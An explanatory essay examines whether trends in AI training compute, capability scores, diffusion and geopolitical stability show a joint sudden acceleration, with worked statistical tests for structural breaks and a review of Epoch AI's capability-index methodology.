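# Whether the trends in AI compute, capability, diffusion and geopolitical stability together show a sudden acceleration

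## The claim that four trends have changed pace together

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much computing power goes into each new system, score the systems on tests, and count the people and firms that use them. Political scientists and economists keep records of war and tension between states. Some writers compare several of these trends and conclude that the world has entered a period of faster change, because trends that were already rising began to rise faster at about the same time. Others look at much the same trends and see growth that is very fast but has been about equally fast for years.

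The writer Benjamin Todd guesses in his 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that, even without an acceleration, present trends would bring something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what a skilled human can) in three to four years. He thinks an acceleration could bring it in one to two.

### What the four series measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to fit its data. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, says training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, based on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI.

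Capability is harder to measure. The usual method is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers, which allows different models to be compared. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time, because once the best models get nearly everything right, it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Trend charts normally follow the frontier model, the most capable at each date, so the line rises in a step whenever a new model beats the record. One such step came on November 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its ECI score as 174, against 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

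METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.

Diffusion, the spread of AI use among people, firms and countries, is measured by the number or share of people or firms using AI. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) puts the number of people who have used AI tools at more than 1.2 billion in under three years. For the United States, Microsoft estimates that 28.3 percent of working-age people used AI in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* explains that the company bases its estimates on anonymous data from its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Figures for firms come from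 surveys. CFG cites data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, showing that 13.5 percent of EU enterprises used AI in early 2024, up from 8 percent in 2023.

Geopolitical stability, meaning the absence of war, threats and severe tension between states, differs from the other three trends. Researchers count armed conflicts and the deaths in them. Economists compute the share of newspaper articles that discuss wars and threats of war. Forecasters estimate the probability of particular events; CFG cites a 30 percent chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2035. None of these measures naturally tends to double. The direction is also reversed, since acceleration here would mean that stability was falling faster than before.

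### How steady growth comes to look sudden

The growth rate of a quantity is the proportion by which it rises per unit of time. A quantity that starts at x₀ and grows at a constant rate g each year grows exponentially, reaching x₀(1 + g)^t after t years. The time it takes to double, called the doubling time, is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, however large the quantity gets.

Growth rate and doubling time are two ways of expressing the same information. Training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year, the middle of CFG's range, doubles about every five and a half months. Bogaart and colleagues describe the growth in quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity both ways, as about 2.5-fold a year and as a doubling every nine months.

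The table gives the value of a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, and the height of each point on the chart as a share of the chart's full height.

| Year | Value | Ordinary axis, chart ends in year 5 | Ordinary axis, chart ends in year 10 | Logarithmic axis, chart ends in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 13% | 0.4% | 20% |
| 4 | 16 | 50% | 1.6% | 40% |
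| 5 | 32 | 100% | 3% | 50% |
| 8 | 256 | | 25% | 80% |
| 9 | 512 | | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 1,024 | | 100% | 100% |

On an ordinary axis, steady exponential growth always seems to take off near the right-hand edge of the chart, because the last doubling fills the top half and the last 3.3 doublings fill the top nine tenths. On the chart that ends in year 5, the line seems to shoot up in years 4 and 5. On the chart that ends in year 10, those same two years look flat and the take-off seems to come around year 8, although the growth rate did not change in year 4 or year 8. Training compute growing 4.5-fold a year goes through 3.3 doublings in about eighteen months, so a chart of it on an ordinary axis will show a dramatic take-off in the most recent eighteen months, whatever year it is drawn.

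On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, without the illusion of acceleration, and a higher growth rate makes the line steeper. The line bends upward when the growth rate itself rises, which is acceleration in the strict sense.

METR plots its time horizons on a logarithmic axis. The Indian Express quotes its chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying she had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line", which represented a doubling roughly every seven months. The newspaper then describes a sharp upward turn, to a doubling every three to four months. A logarithmic axis makes real changes of pace like this look small. The turn may look like a modest kink, but a seven-month doubling multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 in a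 year, while a four-month doubling multiplies it by 8.

The ECI needs separate handling because its scale behaves like a logarithm. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. If that holds, a steady ten points a year means two doublings a year, so a straight line on the ECI represents exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. Acceleration on the ECI therefore means gaining more points per year than before, and the percentage rise in the score is not a useful measure of it.

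Much of the confusion comes from loose use of the word "acceleration". CFG calls the growth of training compute "remarkably consistent" and, a few paragraphs later, counts it among AI's "accelerating inputs". In everyday speech both descriptions can pass, because compute that grows 4.5-fold a year adds more FLOP each year than the year before. But every exponential accelerates in that sense, so using the word this way doesn't show whether someone thinks the pace has changed.

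### The claim as an argument

Set out in full, the case for a sudden joint acceleration has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Each of the four series has changed pace.
2. The series can be combined without the combination itself creating the change.
3. The changes fall close together in time and share a cause.
4. Nobody picked the series, the dates or the scales for the result.

Therefore there has been a regime change: a lasting change of slope that several series share and that a common mechanism produced.

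Premise 1 concerns each series separately. Showing that a series has changed pace requires comparing its growth rate with one from an earlier period on the same measure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, but this is only one growth rate. The rise from 8 to 13.5 percent in Eurostat's data also gives only one, since it covers a single interval between two surveys.

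The reason for premise 2 is easiest to see when everything is measured in the same unit. Suppose one company's revenue grows about threefold a year and a smaller company's grows tenfold. Their combined revenue will at first grow at close to the larger company's rate, but as the smaller one catches up, the combined growth rate will climb towards tenfold. The total accelerates even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd finds something close to this in the revenue of AI developers, where OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Unlike revenues, FLOP, benchmark points, users and newspaper articles can't simply be added together, so anyone who combines them must first choose a scale and a weight for each, and those choices can also make the combined trend change pace.

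Premise 3 holds only if the four changes came close enough together to count as one event and were causally connected, since changes in the same year could still be a coincidence. Bogaart and colleagues date a faster rise in capability from late 2024, when developers began to build models that reason at length before they answer, and they mention the possibility that AI is now speeding up AI research. Either development could raise capability scores, and better products could then attract more users. It is much harder to see how either would have started a war. CFG does describe links between AI and great-power politics, above all the rivalry over Taiwan's chip factories, but it puts the wars in Ukraine and Gaza under a separate heading for uncertainty outside AI. A defender of the full claim would have to explain how the AI trends are connected to the change in geopolitical stability, or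 else drop stability from the claim.

The last premise is mostly about how the chart was made. Whoever draws an overlay (a chart or argument that sets several series side by side on adjusted axes) chooses which series to include, where they start and how far to stretch each axis. With enough freedom in these choices, they can line up bends in unrelated series, and the finished chart doesn't show how many other series they tried and left out.

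If one of the premises fails, a regime change may still have happened, but this argument gives no reason to believe it.

### Two weaker claims

Much of the evidence that people offer for a regime change really supports something smaller.

A more modest claim is that growth is fast but steady. CFG makes roughly this claim about training compute. Naam makes it about capability, writing that ECI scores "have been rising steadily for years", and adds that benchmark charts make the technology look better than it is. Using internal figures from Google and OpenAI, he estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine and sixteen minutes respectively, whereas extrapolation from benchmarks would suggest tasks more than thirty times as long. He accepts that Anthropic's own models have improved faster recently but attributes much of this to the company catching up after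 being behind. If growth is steady in all four series, premise 1 is false and the argument fails.

The other smaller claim is that only one trend has accelerated, and capability is the obvious candidate. Bogaart and colleagues hold that the ECI has risen faster since late 2024. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores for Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes that report as confirmation that AI is already speeding up its own development ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He grants that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single jump,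 with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. Todd, writing before METR's report, compared benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power, and found it too early to tell.

Even if all of this is right, the four-series claim could still be wrong, because proof that capability accelerated would establish only one of the four parts of premise 1. It would not show whether compute, diffusion and relations between states also changed pace.

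### Partial versions of the claim

No published index appears to combine all four kinds of data series, though the literature is scattered and one could exist. The claim circulates only in partial forms.

Two sources come fairly close to the idea of a joint, sudden change. In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) argue that AI develops through long quiet periods and rapid transitions. However, the four dimensions of their model are capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national rules, and they leave fitting the model to data for later work. Globaia, a website of annotated charts, shows compute, capability and employers' demand for AI skills side by side under the title "The Acceleration", but it includes no data series on relations between states.

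Published indices are narrower. Microsoft's 2025 report has three separate indices, for frontier models, infrastructure and diffusion, which roughly match three of the four series. The business school IMD does publish a single reading, the *AI Safety Clock*, which expresses the risk from AI that escapes human control as minutes to midnight. In March 2026 IMD moved it from twenty minutes to eighteen, citing AI in military systems among other things. But the clock tracks the sophistication of AI systems, their autonomy and their ability to act in the world, so a war in which AI played no part would have no obvious place in it.

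CFG's survey comes closest to covering all four subjects in one document. It gives growth rates for compute, a doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, and adoption rates from surveys. Its account of geopolitics is mostly narrative, with a few figures on trade and the odds of an invasion. The survey doesn't put the four trends on a common scale or give a date when they are supposed to have changed pace.

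## Steady growth, acceleration, jump and break: how to tell them apart

The argument's first premise, that each series has changed pace, is a claim about the shape of a curve. Several different shapes look alike over a few years of noisy data but lead to very different futures.

### The rival shapes

Let x be the quantity and y its natural logarithm, so that the slope of y against time t is approximately the growth rate. The ECI already behaves like a logarithm, so for the ECI y is the score itself. T is the date of a change, if there is one.

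| Shape | Formula | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | y = a + bt | b throughout |
| Level shift | y = a + bt before T, a + d + bt from T on | b on both sides of a single jump of size d |
| Slope change | y = a + bt before T, a + bt + c(t − T) from T on | b before T, b + c afterwards |
| Quadratic in logs | y = a + bt + ct² | b + 2ct, up by the same amount each year |
| Hyperbolic | x = A / (T* − t)^p | p / (T* − t), infinite at date T* |
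| S-curve (logistic) | x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − s))) | r(1 − x/K), falling from the start |

Suppose a quantity doubles every year. A level shift worth one doubling puts it permanently one year ahead of its old trend. A slope change to two doublings a year puts it one year ahead after one year and five years ahead after five. Both are structural breaks, because the parameters of the trend change at a specific date. The quadratic and the hyperbola have no such date because their growth rates rise continuously, so any year picked as the turning point is arbitrary.

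On the simplest hyperbola (p = 1), the quantity doubles whenever the time left until T* halves. Forty years before T*, a doubling takes twenty years, the next takes ten and the one after that five. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) presents the world economy this way, with a doubling time that shrinks towards zero at a definite date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so even a hyperbola that fits the past perfectly must stop matching the data before T*.

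The growth rate of an S-curve falls over time, but the early part of the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling K, the growth rate is still 90 percent of its starting value. It falls to half by the inflection point, where the quantity reaches half the ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for fifteen record-setting models and got an inflection point of June 6, 2025, which had already passed. They claimed only that the data alone could not exclude either shape.

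Later results did not fit that curve. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point, but METR's figure more than doubled, from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. The margins of error are wide at such lengths, but the curve's ceiling looks far too low.

A second model in the same paper is more durable. Ge and colleagues treat capability as a product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the ability to reason at length, and prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last of them passes its inflection point. A long exponential could therefore consist of one S-curve after another, and would continue only as long as new ones arrived. The model also makes the two kinds of break, a change in slope and a shift in level, harder to tell apart. When a new technique multiplies capability along an S-curve, the logarithm of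 capability first climbs faster, as it would after a change in slope. Once the technique stops adding gains, the old slope returns at a higher level, which makes the whole episode a gradual level shift.

### Two meanings of "discontinuous"

"Discontinuity" can mean a jump in level or a jump in slope. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI development, designed its measure for jumps in level. The measure is the number of years the gain since the last data point would have taken at the past rate, minus the years that actually passed. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

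The past rate is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly showed something else. They kept the old trend after one surprising point, but generally started a new, faster one after two in a row.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 technological trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and fifteen had one equal to a hundred or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps and traced them to 63 events. Many of the jumps came from trends so irregular that a surprising point meant little. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century that also departed clearly from a well-established trend. One was the first nuclear weapons, which represented about seven thousand years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. Because the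 researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, these counts are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are elsewhere.

Several of the cases are really changes of slope, so the jump in years is less useful than the change in growth rate for identifying a regime change. The 140-year jump in superconductors in 1987 also marked a change in how fast the highest temperature at which any material superconducts was rising, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Airspeed records jumped by only nineteen years in 1956, but their yearly gain then went from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 shortly after the printing press arrived. Grace (2020), who led the work, says the jump at the Pyramid of Djoser was also the start of a burst of faster growth.

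Other jumps mostly disappear when the assumed curve changes. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But their size had grown more like a hyperbola, and the ship was only eleven or thirteen years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, but according to Grace, it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern on many measures.

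A record can also jump when no technology's rate of improvement has changed. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years before any had the range to cross the Atlantic, so their progress didn't affect the record for the fastest crossing. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI trend lines that follow the best model at each date are also records, so they can jump or bend when a faster-growing series of models overtakes a slower one, even if each grows as steadily as before.

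### Testing for a break, step by step

Here are ten made-up yearly observations of a quantity, in logarithms to base 2, so that one unit is one doubling.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 10.9 |

Suppose someone who knew the technology had predicted a change of pace after year 5. An analyst could check this prediction with the Chow test, which tests for a break at a date fixed in advance.

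1. Fit one straight line to all ten points by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared gaps between points and line as small as possible. The slope is 1.21 doublings a year and the sum is 1.652.
2. Fit one line to years 1 to 5 and another to years 6 to 10. The slopes are 0.96 and 1.45, and the two sums add up to 0.451.
3. Two lines nearly always fit better than one, because they have four adjustable numbers (parameters) where a single line has two. So divide the improvement by the two extra parameters, and the remaining error by the six observations left over after fitting four parameters. The ratio of the two results is F = [(1.652 − 0.451) / 2] / [0.451 / 6] = 8.0.
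4. If a single line were correct and the errors were independent and normally distributed, F would exceed 5.14 only one time in twenty. It does exceed it, so the test rejects the single line.

At the end of year 8, the same test for a break at the same date would have missed the change, giving F = 2.1 against a threshold of 6.94 for so short a series. Any test needs several observations after a break to detect it, so a negative result soon after the event is weak evidence that nothing happened.

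Usually nobody predicts the date. People look at a chart, notice a bend and test there, and then the ordinary threshold is too lenient, because even a perfectly steady trend with some noise has a place where it seems to bend. The remedy is to compute F at every possible date and compare the largest value with the largest that would turn up by chance if there were no break, which is how the manual for the statistics program Stata explains the method. With at least three points on each side, the ten observations allow five dates:

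| Break after year | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 9.7 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 3.2 |

A simple, cautious correction for five attempts is to test each at the 1 percent level instead of the 5 percent level, which raises the threshold for F to 10.92. The largest F is only 9.7. The result from the same ten numbers is therefore significant only if the date came from prior knowledge rather than from the chart.

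Longer series allow less crude thresholds. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived how such tests behave in large samples. Standard theory does not apply because there is no break date to estimate if the trend never changed. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended the search to several breaks.

The threshold for detecting a break can be much higher when its date is not known in advance. In a worked example from Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012), seven parameters may change and the largest test statistic across the possible dates is 27, just above the 1 percent threshold of 26.72. If nothing had changed, the probability of a statistic at least this large would be 0.008. Had the date been known in advance, the threshold would have been about 18.5 and the probability about 0.0003.

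*Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) reports that even these stricter thresholds perform poorly when a series is highly persistent (each value stays close to the last) or when the size of its errors varies over time. It proposes simulating thresholds for the series at hand. AI records have some of the same problems, since a record stands until another model beats it and values stay above or below the trend for several periods in a row. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) also reviews tests that separate a broken trend from a series in which every shock has a permanent effect. The trend in the second kind of series can appear to change even when its underlying pace has not.

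Rejecting a straight line does not establish a break either, because a smooth curve may fit as well as a break. In the ten-year series, replacing the line with a quadratic adds one parameter and reduces the sum of squared gaps from 1.652 to 0.506. Chance would produce an improvement that large about one time in two hundred. The best pair of lines, with a break after year 3, reduces the sum to 0.390 but uses more parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) weighs fit against complexity, and lower values are better. It equals n ln(S/n) + k ln n, where S is the sum of squared gaps, n the number of observations and k the number of parameters.

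| Model | k | S | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 1.652 | −13.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.506 | −22.9 |
| Two lines, date not counted as a parameter | 4 | 0.390 | −23.2 |
| Two lines, date counted as a parameter | 5 | 0.390 | −20.9 |

The straight line fits much worse than the alternatives, so there is good evidence of acceleration. Whether a break or a smooth curve describes it better depends on whether the break date counts as a parameter, which it should if it came from a search. The F values also suggest a smooth curve, because four different dates fit about equally well, and a sharp break with little noise would have produced one clear peak.

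Another check is how well each curve predicts data it wasn't fitted to. When fitted only to years 1 to 8, the straight line has a typical error of 1.06 doublings in years 9 and 10, the quadratic 0.28, and a pair of lines with a break after year 5 0.40. With only two points to predict, the gap between 0.28 and 0.40 is very weak evidence for the quadratic over the broken line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) bases its comparison of eight curves on a repeated version of this check, which adds one observation at a time and predicts again.

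### The scale objection

Whether a series accelerates depends on the scale of its vertical axis, which all of these tests take as given. Relabelling the axis can straighten any rising trend, for instance by replacing each value with the date at which the trend reached it.

FLOP, users and revenue have a natural zero and a natural unit, so a doubling means the same thing at any size. Capability has no natural zero or unit. Going from 90 to 95 percent on a benchmark may be a greater or smaller advance than going from 40 to 60, and we can't tell which from the scores. The ECI's unit depends on the assumption that a logistic curve relates a model's benchmark score to the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

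Time horizons are measured in minutes of human working time. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose by 426 minutes, more than the 293 minutes gained through all earlier progress. That rise was about 1.3 doublings, and earlier models had been through many more than that. It would be odd to conclude from the gain in minutes that one new version of a model was a bigger advance than everything before it.

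The choice of a logarithmic or linear axis also affects which curve fits best. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of its time horizons, whereas Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. Their method lets the last few models dominate the fit, because a ten percent error is many more minutes on a long horizon than on a short one. By that measure, their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, though they say the two are not directly comparable.

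The objection applies to gradual acceleration but not to a sudden change in slope, because a smooth change of scale can straighten a gradual curve but can't remove a corner. Suppose the slope of y jumps from b to b + c at the value y₀. On any new scale f(y) that is smooth and rising, the slope jumps from f′(y₀)b to f′(y₀)(b + c), so the ratio of the new slope to the old is unchanged. If the pace of progress suddenly doubled on one such scale, it doubled on all of them. The claim that a break occurred is therefore meaningful even if capability has no natural unit.

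The reply holds only at the corner itself, and average slopes over the years on either side can still change with the scale. The data must also be dense enough to show that there is a corner, and the ten noisy points were not. The scale itself may also have a corner. METR's tests combine 66 very short software tasks with much longer ones, and if the two groups differ in how sharply they separate good models from slightly better ones, the measured trend could bend where the measurement shifts from one group to the other.

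Comparing how long models take to cover the same range of scores avoids the problem of an uneven scale. If one group of models took two years to rise from one score to another, and a later group took one year to cover the same range on the same tasks, unevenness in the scale can't explain the difference. But the faster rise wouldn't necessarily have had twice the effect on the world.

### The "jolt" hypothesis

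Orban (2025) goes further in *Jolting Technologies* and hypothesizes that the acceleration of AI capability itself increases for sustained periods. He borrows the idea of a third derivative, the rate at which acceleration changes, from mechanics and calls it the jolt. He measures it as J = C‴/C, where C is capability and C‴ is its third derivative.

This definition is too weak to test for a change of regime. The third derivative of an ordinary exponential e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), so J equals k³, which is always positive even though the growth rate never changes. Orban does note that doubling times shrink only if the relative growth rate C′/C also rises. That condition is acceleration in the strict sense and needs no third derivative. He also offers a dimensionless version, C‴C / (C′C″), which is more useful. It equals 1 for any exponential and 3 for the simplest hyperbola, so a value reliably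 above 1 would be evidence of faster-than-exponential growth.

Measuring a third derivative requires very good data. With equally spaced observations, the estimate combines four neighbouring values with weights of 1, −3, 3 and −1. If the values have independent errors of equal size, the error in the estimate is √20 (about 4.5) times as large. Orban therefore asks for fine-grained, widely used benchmarks with at least five years of results and scores not yet near the maximum, but AI benchmarks rarely stay useful that long.

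Orban has tested his detector only on simulated series. With little noise, it found 95 percent of the jolts and raised a false alarm on 5 percent of the series without one. With a lot of noise, it found 85 percent and raised a false alarm on 15 percent. If one series in ten contained a jolt, about six in ten alarms at the higher noise level would be false. Orban says that validation must wait for suitable real data, so for now the hypothesis offers a definition and a method but no evidence about AI.

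### One economic history, three curves

Economists and others have argued for decades over the shape of a much longer series, the growth of the world's population and output since the start of farming. They all agree that growth is far faster now than in antiquity, but they disagree about how the increase happened.

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that the population's growth rate rose in proportion to its size. More people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and for most of history more output fed more people. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds roughly the same relationship between growth rate and size in a long series of world output. A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its size follows a hyperbola.

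David Roodman's essay, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a more general equation, g = s·y^B, where y is now population or output itself, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. Growth is exponential when B = 0 and follows Kremer's proportionality when B = 1. With any B above zero, y reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE.

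Robin Hanson, another economist, sees the same history as a few long exponential eras with quick transitions between them, the most recent being the Industrial Revolution. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) compares the hyperbola with a simpler alternative, in which the growth rate rose just once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel found that this alternative fitted at least as well and that there was very little evidence of a hyperbolic trend before the rise.

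Much of his case is about data quality. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE appear to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends continuous acceleration, agreed in the comments that the early figures are very weak, and that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 would upset the comparison between the periods before and after it. Spread over the next 1,500 years, such an error changes the growth rate by about 0.027 percentage points a year. A population that doubles every 2,000 years grows by only about 0.035 percent a year, so the error could be nearly as large as the growth rate itself.

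Christiano did not think this favoured a break, because a series of separate exponentials has more parameters than a hyperbola and should fit better for that reason alone. He also pointed out that the best-fitting break comes at a different time in each regional population series, which is what a continuous but noisy process would produce. He saw growth speeding up gradually since 1500, the period with the best data.

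In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form. A claim that one curve fits better means little without an assumption about the errors, for example that they are independent of one another. Long stretches of data above or below a curve then show that it is wrong. When he tested his own model this way, fitting it to the years up to 1700, it gave a probability of only about 0.1 to output as high as that of 1820, and he conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes after all. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, still calls the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with gradual acceleration.

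Twelve thousand years of data show that growth sped up, but not whether it did so gradually or at a break. Rough estimates of early and late growth are enough to show that it sped up. Identifying a break requires accurate observations around the supposed date, because a few wrong values there can create a false break or hide a real one, and the observations before 1500 are too poor for this. AI series are better measured but cover only a few years and perhaps a dozen record-setting models, so they too can show that growth has sped up long before they can show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

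The shape matters most to people who want to extrapolate. If the Industrial Revolution was a single step, it gives little reason to expect another. A hyperbola implies ever faster growth until something stops it, and according to the title of a Slate Star Codex post, something did in 1960. Hanson's eras are separated by breaks, yet he extrapolated from them too, and concluded that the economy might double in days or weeks in the next era.

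## Whether capability growth sped up in 2024

The ECI and METR's time horizon both rose faster after some point in 2024 than in the years just before. How strongly this suggests a lasting increase in the rate of growth depends on how the two measures work and whether the slower years were typical.

### How the ECI works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. It is a relative of item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

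score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, models with capabilities of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 would score about 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. The step from 2.5 to 3 is as large as the others but adds only ten points, because the benchmark is too easy for models at that level. A harder benchmark would show a larger gap between the two best models.

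Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. They chose the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both benchmarks. The data determine only relative positions, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published ECI, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one unit in the paper equal to about 24 ECI points.

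The fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build any particular trend into the scores. But it assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that uses images. The method also uses whole-benchmark averages, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight.

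### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend of scores from 149 models released in the four years to December 2025. Seventeen of them set a record when they came out. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to those seventeen scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The date that fit best was April 8, 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

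The broken line has a better BIC than a single straight line (47.0 against 50.4, where lower is better), even though the calculation penalises it for treating the date of the break as a parameter. Epoch AI puts the corresponding Bayes factor at 5.7, so someone who started with even odds should now favour the broken line by nearly six to one. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The 90 percent interval is 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. The researchers compared the broken line only with a straight one and left smooth curves for later.

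Ho and colleagues had already run a similar search on nearly the same data. They also found a break in April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or 1.95-fold. This fell just short of their threshold for an acceleration, which was a ratio above 2.経Passing the threshold would have been weak evidence anyway, because the procedure wrongly detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average when they ran it on simulated data without one. They recommend it only for flagging periods that deserve a closer look.

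Progress before April 2024 was also very uneven. The table lists a few record-setters from Epoch AI's data and the average pace from each to the next.

| From | To | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, December 2021 (104.0) | GPT-4, March 2023 (125.8) | 17 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (125.8) | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.6) | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.6) | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.4) | 18 |
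| o1-mini, September 2024 (136.4) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (154.0) | 15 |

The top capability score rose about as fast before GPT-4 as it has since early 2024, but barely moved for almost a year in between. The speedup in 2024 could therefore be a return to the earlier pace after a lull instead of the start of a new one. The earliest scores are too uncertain to settle this. The interval for Gopher, a DeepMind model, runs from 82 to 110, and if its true score was near the top of that range, the early rise was much slower than 17 points a year.

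### Eight curves compared

In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI tried more curves and more measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon at 50 percent success, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code. For the mathematics and WeirdML indices, Epoch AI fitted an item-response model to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

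In the table of candidate curves, y is the score (or the logarithm of the time horizon) and t is time.

| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two if the BIC favours a break | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises slowly |
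| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | rises by the same proportion each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at date t₀ |

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

The researchers added one observation at a time and judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores. For the ECI, they started with the data up to June 2024. They chose the error over the following six months as the main criterion in advance. They also ran the comparison on several versions of the data. One version includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another fills in the days between records, because a developer that releases models more often might otherwise seem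 to be improving them faster. Finally, they left out observations one at a time, or in blocks of a tenth of the data, to see whether a different curve would perform best.

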